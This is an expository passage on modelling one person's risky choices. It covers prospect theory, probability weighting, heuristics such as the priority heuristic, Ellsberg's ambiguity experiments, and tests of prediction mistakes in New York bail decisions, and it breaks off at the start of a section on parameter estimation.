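# Learning a person's heuristics and biases from their choices, and the limits of a copy that does not explain its parameters

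## What a model of one person's decisions contains

A model of a person's decisions is a formal description that researchers fit to the person's past choices and use to predict future ones. Economists build such models to study how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. Psychologists have used them to study how doctors and other experts reach judgments, and computer scientists now train them on large records of behaviour. Some models have a few named parameters, such as one for how quickly extra money loses its appeal, while a neural network may have millions of unnamed ones. A model can predict a person's choices well without describing how the person makes them, a distinction psychologists were already writing about in 1960.

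### The parts of the model

Suppose someone can choose between $40 for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying $100 and otherwise nothing. She takes the $40, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. Any of several parts of a model could account for her choice.

The model must include her beliefs about the chances. Here she knows the probability, but if nobody had told her and she estimated it at 30 percent, she would expect the gamble to pay only $30 on average, and that would be enough to explain her choice.

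The model also needs a utility function, which gives the worth of each outcome to her. If the worth of money to her grows with its square root, $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and $100 a utility of 10. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth 5, so she prefers the $40. This is expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It had long dominated the study of such decisions when Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, argued that it describes people badly, partly because people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain.

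That criticism points to another part of the model, probability weighting, which is a function that describes how heavily a stated probability counts in the person's choice. If the woman values money in proportion to its amount but gives a probability of one half a weight of 0.35, the gamble is worth $35 to her and she again takes the $40. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reports that people typically overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones.

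Finally, a person offered the same pair of options on two days may choose differently, and a model that allows only one answer would then be wrong at least once. A choice rule instead turns the values of the options into probabilities of choosing them. A common one gives the probability of taking the $40 as 1 / (1 + e^(−θd)), where d is the value of the $40 minus the value of the gamble and θ measures consistency. With the square-root utilities above, d is about 1.3. She then takes the $40 about 79 percent of the time if θ is 1, about 98 percent if θ is 3, and 50 percent if θ is 0. Numbers such as θ and the exponent of one half in the square root are the model's parameters, and researchers choose the values that best fit her choices.

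A single choice is not enough to identify which part of the model was responsible for it, but more choices help. For example, Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a pair of problems whose payoffs depended on d, the change in the Dow Jones share index between one day's close and the next.

| Option | d below 30 | d from 30 to 35 | d above 35 | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem I, sure sum | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
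| Problem I, gamble | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Problem II, smaller prize | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Problem II, larger prize | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each problem, the two options pay the same if d is below 30. Under expected utility theory, that shared payoff cannot affect which option a person prefers, so anyone who takes the sure sum in Problem I should take the smaller prize in Problem II. Yet 53 percent of the managers took the sure sum and then the larger prize. Expected utility theory cannot produce that pair of choices with any utility function or any beliefs about the Dow Jones, but probability weighting can, because it gives extra weight to certainty. The sure sum in Problem I removes the last chance of ending with nothing, while in Problem II a manager may end with nothing under either option.

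### Heuristics and biases

A person could also reach the same answers by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb based on part of the available information, such as "take the option with the better worst outcome". In the first example, the worst outcomes are $40 and $0, so the rule selects the $40. It doesn't involve beliefs about the chances or probability weighting, and the only part of the utility function it uses is that more money is better than less.

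The rule also yields the money managers' pattern if it has a second step for ties: "if the worst outcomes are equal, take the option with the better best outcome". In Problem I the worst outcomes are $25,000 and $0, so the rule picks the option with the $25,000 minimum. In Problem II both worst outcomes are $0, so the second step picks the option with a best outcome of $75,000 over the one with $25,000. Managers who followed this rule and ignored the probabilities altogether would therefore make the same choices that look like evidence for probability weighting, and two answers per manager are too few to tell which explanation is right.

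Other heuristics keep a little more of the model. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) asked 2,368 people to choose among six gambles with four possible outcomes each. Participants could see the probabilities but had to pay to uncover each payoff. Some used "take-the-best", which here means looking only at what each gamble pays in the most probable outcome. This requires knowing which outcome is most probable, but not its exact probability. "Satisficing" means going through the options until one is good enough, and it adds a parameter, the level that counts as good enough. The study also found a mixture of the two, in which people look only at the most probable outcome and stop at the first satisfactory payoff. All these models may still need a choice rule, because people who follow a heuristic also make mistakes.

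A heuristic is a way of deciding, whereas a bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good choice. Krueger and colleagues used as their standard the best possible trade-off between a decision's payoff and the effort of thinking it through. By that standard, take-the-best is not a bias in environments where the effort of looking further would outweigh the gain, and their calculations showed that such environments exist. Their participants were biased by the same standard, because they generally gathered too little information. Many more of their choices would count as biased if the standard were the highest expected payoff, regardless of the effort of gathering information.

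### When the chances are unknown

The choice between $40 and the gamble involves risk, which is uncertainty in which the chooser knows the probabilities of the outcomes. Nobody told the money managers how likely the Dow Jones was to rise by 35 points, so they faced ambiguity, which is uncertainty in which the chooser knows the probabilities only in part or not at all. An observer cannot always reduce ambiguity to risk by working out from a person's bets what probability the person has in mind. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), describes situations in which people do not bet as if they had one in mind.

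Ellsberg's best-known comparison uses two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The person does not know the ratio in Urn I, but knows that Urn II holds 50 of each colour. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the chosen colour and nothing otherwise. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and most also prefer Urn II when betting on black.

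Let p be the person's probability for red from Urn I. Since the prizes are identical, expected utility theory implies that the person prefers whichever bet is more likely to win, whatever the shape of the utility function. A preference for red from Urn II then means that p is less than one half, and a preference for black from Urn II means that 1 − p is also less than one half, which is impossible because the two must add up to 1. Simple probability weighting, in which a higher probability always counts for more, leads to the same contradiction. The rule about worst outcomes doesn't explain these preferences either. Every bet has $0 as its worst outcome and $100 as its best, so, as Ellsberg noted, a person who followed such a rule would be indifferent.

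The choices fit a model in which the person's confidence in the probabilities matters as well as the probabilities themselves. Ellsberg proposed that many people in this position act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. Tversky and Kahneman later attached the weights directly to events, so that "red from Urn I" and "black from Urn I" can each have less weight than the same color from Urn II.

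The evidence in the 1961 paper was informal. Ellsberg collected answers to hypothetical questions under what he called nonexperimental conditions and gave no counts. He reported that a minority preferred the unknown urn both times, and that a small sample from Urn I, such as one red ball and one black, reduced people's reluctance only somewhat. Some thoughtful people kept to their choices after he showed them the conflict, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate. The preference for Urn II is a bias by the standard of those axioms, but it may simply be what a person wants if he rejects them in this situation after reflection.

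### Copy and explanation

A person's policy is the full mapping from situations to the choices the person makes in them. The $40 is one entry in it. We can judge a model that reproduces this policy very closely as a copy or as an explanation. A copy is a model trained to reproduce a person's choices and judged only by its predictions. An explanation is a stated set of rules and parameters, each of which is a separately testable claim about the person.

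The difference goes back to research on clinicians. In *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) credit the psychologist Hammond with the work that led to "policy capturing", in which a researcher fits a formula to one judge's judgments. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, the psychologist Paul Hoffman (1960) asked what we can learn about the judge from such a formula. His simplest formula was a weighted sum, which multiplies each piece of information about a patient by a weight and adds up the results.

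Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores per person. The best weighted sum of the scores correlated .948 with Judge 15's ratings and .829 with Judge 18's, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the judges rated the same profiles again several days later, their reliability was only .876 for Judge 15 and .836 for Judge 18. The formula therefore captured practically everything that was consistent in Judge 15's ratings, which raises the question of whether a formula might replace the judge.

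Hoffman nevertheless argued that even perfect prediction would not show that the mental process had been discovered. Suppose a judge sees two scores, X and Y, and the formula X + Y predicts the judgments. The formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root equals (X + Y)². With scores of 3 and 4, both formulas give 7. A person using the long formula would square, multiply and take a root, while a person using the short one would only add, but no one could tell from the judgments which formula had been used.

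The two formulas agree only when X + Y is not negative. With scores of 2 and −5, the sum is −3 and the root is 3, so a researcher who had seen only positive scores could separate the formulas by trying some negative ones. But a third formula, which takes the root and then restores the minus sign, agrees with the sum everywhere. A researcher can use new situations to tell procedures apart only if their outputs sometimes differ.

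Hoffman called a formula that matches a clinician's judgments a "paramorphic representation", a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a test of chemical composition can't distinguish them, but optical tests show that their crystal structures differ. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Similarly, a formula may correctly predict a clinician's judgments from the information the clinician was given without establishing how the clinician reached them.

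With real judges, the rival formulas are not exactly equivalent and the data are noisy. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper, who judged sociability from eight personality scores, said that he considered some scores in pairs and paid attention mainly to extreme values. A formula built to this description correlated .88 with his judgments, while the plain weighted sum correlated .91. Hoffman concluded only that the complicated formula had no demonstrable advantage, and he warned against generalising from one person. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed clinicians' judgments collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl and found that formulas sensitive to how widely a patient's scores are scattered fitted better than the weighted sum. Evidence can therefore favour one formula over another, but the better-fitting formula still describes only the judge's outputs.

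Hoffman was not much troubled by this. Models, he wrote, need not resemble any "actual" state of affairs, and prediction suffices for scientific purposes. That is defensible as long as the copy is used in situations like those on which researchers fitted it. An explanation also predicts choices in other situations. If the woman who took the $40 has the square-root utility function and weights probabilities at face value, she should start to prefer the gamble when the probability of winning $100 rises to about 63 percent. If she goes by the worst outcome, she should still take the $40 at 99 percent, and she should see no point in paying to learn the probability. A copy trained only on gambles with a probability of one half could be equally accurate on those gambles in either case.

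With a record of a person's choices and a model of those choices, we can ask what the person's parameters are, whether the copy predicts choices that were not used to fit it, and whether it explains how the person chooses.

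## Choosing decisions that tell heuristics apart

A choice reveals how a person decides only if the candidate explanations predict different choices. Almost anyone would take $50 for certain over a 50% chance of $40, whether they have a curved utility function, weight probabilities unevenly or look only at the worst outcomes, so this choice favours none of those explanations. A researcher who can pick the questions should therefore first work out what each explanation predicts for them.

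### Three choices and a fourth

Suppose there are three candidate explanations of how a woman chooses. Under curved utility, an amount x is worth x^0.6 to her, and she takes probabilities at face value. Under probability weighting, an amount x is worth x to her, but she weights probabilities by the formula that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. Under the rule "better worst outcome", she compares only the least that each option can pay. An observer offers her three choices, each between a sure sum and a gamble. The table gives the worth of the sure sum, then the worth of the gamble, then the predicted choice.

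| Choice | Curved utility | Probability weighting | Better worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 for sure, or a 50% chance of $100 | 9.8 against 7.9: sure | 45 against 42: sure | 45 against 0: sure |
| $10 for sure, or a 5% chance of $100 | 4.0 against 0.8: sure | 10 against 13: gamble | 10 against 0: sure |
| $1 for sure, or a 50% chance of $100 | 1.0 against 7.9: gamble | 1 against 42: gamble | 1 against 0: sure |

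With curved utility, a sum's value is its dollar amount raised to the power 0.6, so $100 is worth 15.8. A 50 percent chance of $100 is then worth 7.9 and a 5 percent chance is worth 0.8, while a sure $45 is worth 9.8, a sure $10 is worth 4.0 and a sure $1 is worth 1.

The weighting formula is w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains. When p is 0.5, p^γ and (1 − p)^γ are both 0.655, and their sum is 1.310. Raising that sum to the power 1/0.61 gives a denominator of 1.558, so the weight is 0.655 / 1.558 = 0.42 and the gamble is worth $42. When p is 0.05, p^γ is 0.161, (1 − p)^γ is 0.969 and the denominator is 1.222, so the weight is 0.13 and the gamble is worth $13.

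All three explanations predict the sure sum in the $45 choice, but that choice helps to rule out a simple taste for risk. Suppose an amount x is worth x^a to a woman who weights outcomes by their stated probabilities. She prefers the 5% gamble to $10 only if a is above 1.30, and she prefers $45 to the 50% gamble only if a is below 0.87, so no power function fits both choices. A utility function that curves upwards for small sums and downwards for larger ones could still fit them, so this pair of answers rules out power functions but not expected utility theory.

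A person may also have both a curved utility function and uneven weights. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates combine the weighting above with an exponent of 0.88 for gains. For someone with those parameters, $10 is worth 7.59 and the 5% gamble is worth 7.57, so she is nearly indifferent and a single answer from her would be close to random. Lowering the sure sum to $5 makes a better question. The $5 is worth 4.12 to her, so she should gamble. The woman with utility x^0.6 and no weighting should still take the $5, because it is worth 2.6 to her and the gamble is worth 0.8.

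If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being a slip, a woman with curved utility will still give the answers that point to probability weighting about 8 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9). Asking the $10 question five times and taking the majority cuts the chance of a wrong answer to that question from 10 percent to about 1 percent, but only if the slips are independent, and they won't be if she remembers her earlier answers. *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* discusses how to estimate which strategy a person most likely used from noisy answers, a task it calls "strategy classification".

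A question with two options can split the candidate explanations into at most two groups, but a longer menu can separate more of them. Suppose the woman may take $1 for sure, a 50% chance of $100 or a 5% chance of $1,000. If she follows the rule about worst outcomes, she takes the sure dollar. If her utility is curved, she takes the 50% gamble, which has an expected utility of 7.9, against 3.2 for the 5% gamble and 1 for the dollar. If she weights probabilities, she takes the 5% gamble, which is worth $132 to her, against $42 for the 50% gamble and $1 for the sure dollar.

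*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition under which choices from a menu like this one reveal the mix of "types" behind them. The types can be different people or one person's states on different days. In the paper's model, p = Mπ, where p lists how often each option was chosen, each column of M lists how often one type chooses each option, and π is the unknown mix of types. The condition holds if the analyst can assign each type a different option that the type might choose. If no such assignment exists, as must happen when there are fewer options than types, even unlimited data from that menu cannot reveal the mix. If at least one exists, the mix is identifiable for almost all values of M, and if exactly one exists, it is identifiable for all of them.

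In the three-option menu, each type always takes its own option, so a woman who takes the sure dollar 20 percent of the time is using the worst-outcome rule that often. When different types can choose the same option, the analyst also needs values for the entries of M to work out the mix. The list of types must also be complete. If it omits people who go for the largest prize, the analyst would mistake them for people who overweight small probabilities, because both would take the 5% chance of $1,000.

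### The priority heuristic

A rule that was missing from the list above gives the same answers to the three choices as curved utility. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people choose between two gambles by going through up to three comparisons and stopping at the first that settles the matter. For gambles that involve only gains, the steps are:

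1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the option with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the option whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the option with the higher maximum gain.

The heuristic rounds a tenth of the top prize to a "prominent number" such as 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. For a top prize of $100, this gives $10. The minimum gains differ by enough in the $45 and $10 choices, so the heuristic picks the sure sum. In the $1 choice they differ by too little, so the second step compares the chances of getting the minimum. That chance is 100% for the sure option and 50% for the gamble, so the heuristic picks the gamble.

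A choice in the paper between $5 for sure and a 5% chance of $100 separates this rule from curved utility. The minimum gains differ by only $5 and their probabilities by only 5 points, so the rule reaches its third step and predicts the gamble, while curved utility predicts choosing the $5. With this fourth question, each of the four explanations predicts a different set of answers.

Brandstätter and colleagues based the order of the steps partly on earlier research and partly on a small experiment with 41 students in Linz. In each problem, both gambles had a minimum gain of zero, so only the probabilities and the maximum gains could affect the choice. For example, 88 percent preferred a 50% chance of €500 to a 10% chance of €2,500. Over four such problems, an average of 81 percent chose the gamble with the less likely minimum, which is why probability comes before maximum gain. The researchers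 called the threshold of a tenth "a first, crude estimate" and did not adjust it to fit the data.

They then used the rule to predict what the majority chose in problems from earlier studies. They compared it mainly with cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model, using parameters that researchers had fitted to other sets of problems. The priority heuristic correctly predicted all 14 majority choices in a set of simple problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, while cumulative prospect theory averaged 64 percent. In 90 problems with five outcomes per gamble, the heuristic was right 87 percent of the time and cumulative prospect theory 87 or 67 percent, depending on the parameters. For 56 choices inferred from the sums that people considered equal in value to a gamble, the heuristic was right 89 percent of the time and cumulative prospect theory 80 or 75 percent.

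The heuristic can also generate a cycle of preferences, which is impossible in any theory that gives each gamble a fixed value. In a 1969 experiment with a series of five gambles, most choices favoured each gamble over the next, starting with a 29% chance of $5.00 over a 33% chance of $4.75. Yet most also favoured the last gamble, a 46% chance of $4.00, over the first. The probabilities of neighbouring gambles differ by only 4 or 5 percentage points, too little for the heuristic's second step to settle the choice, so it selects the gamble with the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles the difference is 17 points, which is enough for it to select the more probable win.

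This is impressive for a rule with no fitted parameters, but the problems suited it. In each of the 14 simple problems and the 90 problems with five outcomes, the gambles had equal or similar expected payoffs, so a rule that never weighs gains against probabilities could not lose much on average by choosing the worse one. The rule does much worse on other problems. Given $100 for sure or a 99% chance of $1,000, the minimum gains differ by exactly a tenth of the maximum gain, so the rule selects the $100, which hardly anyone would take.

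Brandstätter and colleagues exclude such cases by saying that the heuristic models difficult decisions and doesn't apply when expected payoffs are strikingly different. This presumably also excludes the choice between $1 and a 50% chance of $100. They then need to explain how a person recognises an easy choice, since the heuristic was supposed to make comparing expected payoffs unnecessary.

Majority choices are also weak evidence about an individual. In one of the 14 simple problems, 65 percent of people made the choice that the heuristic predicts. This counted as a success, although the heuristic was wrong about the other 35 percent. Even the cycle could appear in the averages when no individual has cyclical preferences, just as an electorate can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when each voter has a consistent ranking. *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, which set out to test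 the psychological steps behind the priority heuristic, concluded that strict tests of earlier heuristics of this kind had led to a more critical view of their validity and scope.

### Records of information search

Researchers can also observe how a person gathers information before she chooses. A computer screen can hide each payoff and probability until she clicks on it, which produces a record of what she looked at and in what order. Explanations that predict the same choices may still predict different records. To multiply payoffs by probabilities, she has to combine each payoff with its own probability. The priority heuristic doesn't require this, because she compares the two minimum gains and then the two probabilities.

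Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, used search records to test the heuristic. The heuristic captured some of the variation in how much attention people paid to the outcomes, but it could not account for how often they moved back and forth between outcomes and their probabilities.

The finding counts against the heuristic as a description of the process, though some of these movements may be consistent with it. Brandstätter and colleagues assume that people read all the information once before starting on the steps, and a person reading from left to right will move from a payoff to its probability. Looking at two numbers in succession also does not prove that she multiplied them. The record is therefore better evidence against the heuristic's steps than for any particular alternative.

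Krueger and colleagues collected search records on a larger scale in the experiment with six gambles and hidden payoffs. They turned each of 47,360 decisions into a grid showing which of the 24 payoffs the participant had opened, then used a clustering algorithm to group similar grids. Besides the heuristics described earlier, they found a group of decisions in which people opened nearly every payoff, as calculating expected payoffs requires, and another in which people opened none and picked a gamble at random. The choice alone could not have distinguished these two groups, because a random pick is sometimes the best gamble.

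Because the probabilities were always visible, the clicks do not show how often people went back to them. The charge for each click also gave participants a reason to use simpler strategies than they might if looking were free.

### Separating attitudes to ambiguity from beliefs

When the chances are unknown, a refusal to bet can have two explanations even without any heuristics. A woman who declines to bet that the Dow Jones will rise by more than 35 points tomorrow may think the rise unlikely, or she may dislike bets with unknown odds. To separate the two, an observer can first find the event's matching probability. He lets her choose between a prize if the Dow Jones rises by more than 35 points and the same prize if she wins a draw with a known chance, and he varies that chance until she is indifferent. Suppose she is indifferent at 28 percent, which is then the matching probability. The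 curvature of her utility function does not affect this number, because the prize is the same in both options.

The observer next finds the matching probability of the opposite event, that the Dow Jones does not rise by more than 35 points. Suppose it is 0.52. As with red and black in Ellsberg's urn, her probabilities for the two events must add up to 1, whatever she believes. Her two matching probabilities add up to only 0.80, and the shortfall of 0.20 measures her aversion to ambiguity.

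A person may also respond too little to differences in likelihood, treating every unknown chance as closer to even than she believes it to be. Measuring this takes three events that cover all possibilities, such as a change in the Dow Jones below 30, from 30 to 35, and above 35. Suppose her matching probabilities for these events are 0.46, 0.16 and 0.28, an average of 0.30, and those for their opposites are 0.34, 0.64 and 0.52, an average of 0.50. For someone with no special attitude to ambiguity, the averages would be one third and two thirds whatever her beliefs, a gap of 0.33. This person's gap is only 0.20, so her matching probabilities move 60 percent as much as her beliefs do.

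If her matching probability m is a linear function of her belief P, m = τ + σP, then σ is 0.6 and τ is 0.1. Her belief that the Dow Jones will rise by more than 35 points is therefore (0.28 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.3. This method works only if the line is the same for all the events. It would give the wrong belief if, for example, she felt well informed about large rises but not about small ones.

### Decisions with high stakes

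Prizes in experiments are usually small, and people may not decide about a house or a patient the way they decide about $10. Krueger and colleagues found signs of this even with modest stakes. When the possible payoffs were more spread out, fewer participants looked only at the most probable outcome and stopped at the first satisfactory payoff. More of them also checked what the promising gambles paid in the second most probable outcome. A rule that fits someone's small choices may therefore fail to describe her large ones, which is a reason to study high-stakes decisions too.

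Game shows come closest to an experiment. On *Deal or No Deal*, contestants choose between a cash offer and a set of sealed prizes. The possible amounts are on display, so contestants know the chances, and the sums can be large. But contestants applied to appear and producers selected them, so they may not be typical. They also face later offers only if they refused the earlier ones, so a researcher who looks only at late rounds will see mostly people who like risk or whose luck has changed what they will accept.

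Insurance records cover far more people, but they leave out what buyers may know about their own risk. Suppose a man pays an extra $50 a year to reduce the deductible on his car insurance, the part of a claim that he must pay himself, by $500. Judging by the insurer's records, he has a 5% chance of a claim, so the reduction is worth $25 on average. Two explanations fit his purchase. He may be overweighting a small probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting for losses, 5% counts as about 11%, which makes the reduction worth about $56. Or he may know that he drives badly and put his chance of a claim at 12%, which makes the reduction worth $60 without any weighting.

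In emergency medicine, the records may also lack outcomes for some patients. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who decides whether to order a stress test for a possible heart attack. In this example, the records show whether a patient had had a heart attack only if the doctor ordered the test. The doctor may also have noticed something while examining the patient that nobody wrote down. Comparing tested patients with untested ones therefore doesn't show whether she chose well, but variation unrelated to the patients can help. For instance, staffing shortages on certain days of the week may change how many patients get tests without changing the kinds of patients.

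Judges decide whether to release defendants on bail before trial, and the records again show what defendants did only if a judge released them. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) points out that a gap between the release rates of white and Black defendants reflects unobserved differences in risk as well as discrimination.

The records may also omit the stakes for the judge. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some bail cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which is consistent with the recommendations reducing the judges' liability for mistakes. An analyst who ignored liability might have mistaken the increase for a change in what the judges believed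 about the defendants.

### Prediction mistakes in New York bail decisions

Rambachan developed a test for systematic mistakes and applied it to pretrial decisions in New York City, where judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge who releases a defendant with a bad record may have underestimated that risk, but she may also think detaining such a person would do great harm, or have learned something reassuring in the courtroom. The test checks whether some weighting of the harms of release and detention, together with some courtroom information, could make all of a judge's decisions consistent with accurate beliefs.

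The judge in this model gives one weight to the error of releasing someone who then fails to appear and another to the error of detaining someone who would have appeared. She releases a defendant if the risk, given everything she knows, is below a threshold set by the two weights. Rambachan lets the weights differ between judges and lets each judge have any private information. The main restriction is that only certain recorded characteristics, such as race and age, may affect the weights. The others, such as the defendant's record of missed court dates, may affect only her estimate of the risk. Without such a restriction nobody could detect a mistake, because any pattern of decisions would be correct under some set of weights.

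The judge therefore has a single risk threshold for defendants of the same race and age. She should release only groups whose risk of failing to appear is at or below it, and detain only groups whose risk is at or above it. If a released group fails to appear more often than a detained group would have, she has ranked the two groups wrongly, and neither her private information nor how she weighs the two kinds of mistake can explain the error.

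The risk among detained defendants is unknown, but we can put an upper limit on it because judges rotate through courtrooms, which gives lenient and strict judges similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 low-risk defendants, and 5 of those released fail to appear. Even if the 5 they detain would also have failed to appear, the total would be at most 10 of every 100. Now suppose a strict judge releases 80 of every 100 similar defendants, and 4 of those released fail to appear. Then at most 6 of the 20 she detains would have failed to appear, a risk of at most 30 percent. If 35 percent of the high-risk defendants she releases fail to appear, and they are of the same race and age as the low-risk defendants she detains, she has made a systematic prediction mistake.

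Rambachan started from 1,460,462 arrest cases between November 2008 and November 2013. About 758,000 of them involved a pretrial release decision, and the main sample kept about 569,000 of these, heard by 265 judges. The tests covered the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000 and together heard 243,118.

Dividing defendants by every recorded characteristic would have produced 134,062 groups with about four cases in each. Rambachan instead trained a machine-learning model on defendants released by other judges to predict failure to appear, and sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk within each category that could affect the costs. The test compared released defendants in the upper five bands with detained defendants in the lower five.

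Twelve of the 25 judges failed the test when the costs could depend on race and age. At the 5% level, one or two of the 25 would be expected to fail by chance, so Rambachan corrected for testing many judges at once, which left five failures, or 20 percent. The corrected figure was 24 percent when the costs could depend on no characteristics or on race alone, and 32 percent when they could depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. In principle, letting the costs depend on more characteristics can only make it easier for a judge to pass, so the rise to 32 percent presumably comes from the different groupings and prediction models used. The test gives only a lower bound on how many judges make prediction mistakes, so the remaining judges may also make them.

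Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report that for every judge who failed the uncorrected test, the largest violation involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest bands of predicted risk. In the middle bands, where defendants are more alike, all the judges' decisions were consistent with accurate beliefs. With costs that depended on race and age, the estimated share of mistaken decisions among the judges who failed ranged from 6 to 42 percent, with a median of 31 percent.

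The judges' beliefs also varied too little between the lowest and highest bands wherever the data were informative. Rambachan measures this variation as a ratio of odds. Suppose the true risks of two groups are 80 and 20 percent, which are odds of 4 and 1/4, a ratio of 16. A judge who believes the risks are 67 and 33 percent has odds of 2 and 1/2, a ratio of 4, so her beliefs vary a quarter as much as they should. A judge who believes the risks are 75 and 43 percent also has a ratio of 4. The data can therefore show that a judge reacts too little to differences in risk without showing how high she thinks the risks are.

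The result depends on the assumption about costs. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which judges may learn about in court but the data do not record. If having a family made defendants more likely to miss court and also made judges more reluctant to detain them, the test could classify a preference as a mistake. Albright's finding suggests another possibility, that a judge's fear of blame depends on a defendant's past record, which the test assumes does not affect costs.

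There is also some doubt about the comparison between judges, which assumes that they received similar cases. Checks supported this assumption in the sample as a whole and in every subgroup except young Black defendants. That exception matters because, when the test allowed judges to weigh errors differently by defendants' race and age, the largest violation involved Black defendants for three quarters of the judges who failed the uncorrected test. But Rambachan and Ludwig obtained similar results when they instead made direct assumptions about how much riskier detained defendants were than released ones. All the cases predate 2019, when New York substantially changed its bail rules.

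Even if the assumptions hold, the study identifies a bias but not the heuristic that produces it. A judge might react too little to risk because she skips parts of the file, or because she assesses defendants by how closely they resemble a typical defendant who flees. Rambachan leaves tests of such mechanisms to other work. A record of which parts of each file the judge read, and in what order, would help distinguish these explanations.

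## Estimating one person's parameters and checking the estimate

Once a person has answered well-chosen questions, an analyst can estimate her parameters from the answers. A fitting program will return numbers for almost any set of answers, including those of someone who decides by a process the model leaves out. The analyst therefore needs to check whether the method can recover known parameters, and whether the same person would get similar numbers next week.

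### The formula and the fit

In cumulative prospect theory, a gamble is worth the weighted sum of what its outcomes are worth:

V = π₁v(x₁) + π₂v(x₂) + … + πₙv(xₙ)

Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, fitted a version with seven parameters to the choices of 64 people. A gain of x is worth x^α and a loss of x is worth −λx^α. The parameter α sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and λ sets how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. The weighting function is

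w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where γ sets the curvature and δ the height. Gains and losses have separate values of γ and δ, and the seventh parameter is θ, the consistency parameter in the choice rule.

The weight π of a gain is w of the chance of winning at least that amount, minus w of the chance of winning more. Losses work the same way, using the chances of losing at least that amount and of losing more. For example, suppose a gamble offers a 10% chance of €100, a 40% chance of €50 and otherwise nothing. A person with the median estimates from the study's first session has α = 0.52, γ = 0.69 and δ = 0.84 for gains, and θ = 0.46. For this person, the €100 has a weight of 0.16. The chance of winning at least €50 is 50%, which has a weight of 0.46, so the €50 gets the remaining 0.30. The prizes are worth 11.0 and 7.6 to this person, which makes the gamble worth about 4.0. A sure €20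 is worth 4.7. The choice rule turns the difference of 0.7 into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.46 × 0.7)), so the person takes the €20 about 58% of the time.

Fitting reverses this calculation to estimate the parameters from the person's choices. The analyst picks trial values for the parameters, computes the worth of every option, and uses the choice rule to find the probability of each answer the person gave. If the slips are independent, the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole series. A search program then adjusts the trial values until it can't raise the likelihood further, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood. In practice, the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of several hundred probabilities is too small to handle conveniently.

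Suppose a woman chooses between a 50% chance of $100 and a sure sum, and makes this choice five times for each of four sure sums. To keep the example small, assume she takes probabilities at face value, so α and θ are the only parameters. The table shows how often she would take the sure sum under each of three pairs of values for α and θ.

| Sure sum | She took it | α = 0.4, θ = 1.6 | α = 0.5, θ = 1 | α = 0.6, θ = 0.55 |
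|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 time in 5 | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| $20 | 2 times in 5 | 56% | 37% | 26% |
| $40 | 4 times in 5 | 88% | 79% | 66% |
| $60 | 5 times in 5 | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| Likelihood of all 20 answers | | 0.00012 | 0.00016 | 0.00007 |

Her answers are only 1.3 times as likely under the middle pair as under the left-hand pair, and 2.4 times as likely as under the right-hand pair. After twenty answers, her curvature could therefore still be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the plausible values for her consistency span a factor of three.

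The two parameters trade off because θ multiplies differences in utility, and α determines how large those differences are. $100 is worth 6.3 when α is 0.4 and 15.8 when α is 0.6, so a higher α with a smaller θ produces much the same choices. Scheibehenne and Pachur estimated prospect theory's parameters and found a correlation of −0.92 between the group averages of α and θ. They found a similar correlation, −0.82, in a rival theory called the transfer-of-attention-exchange model.

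Part of the problem comes from the units of utility. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fixes the scale by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. On that scale, the three pairs in the table have consistency values of 10.1, 10.0 and 8.7. The predictions don't change, but the woman's consistency now looks fairly well determined, and most of the uncertainty is about her curvature.

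### Borrowing information from other people

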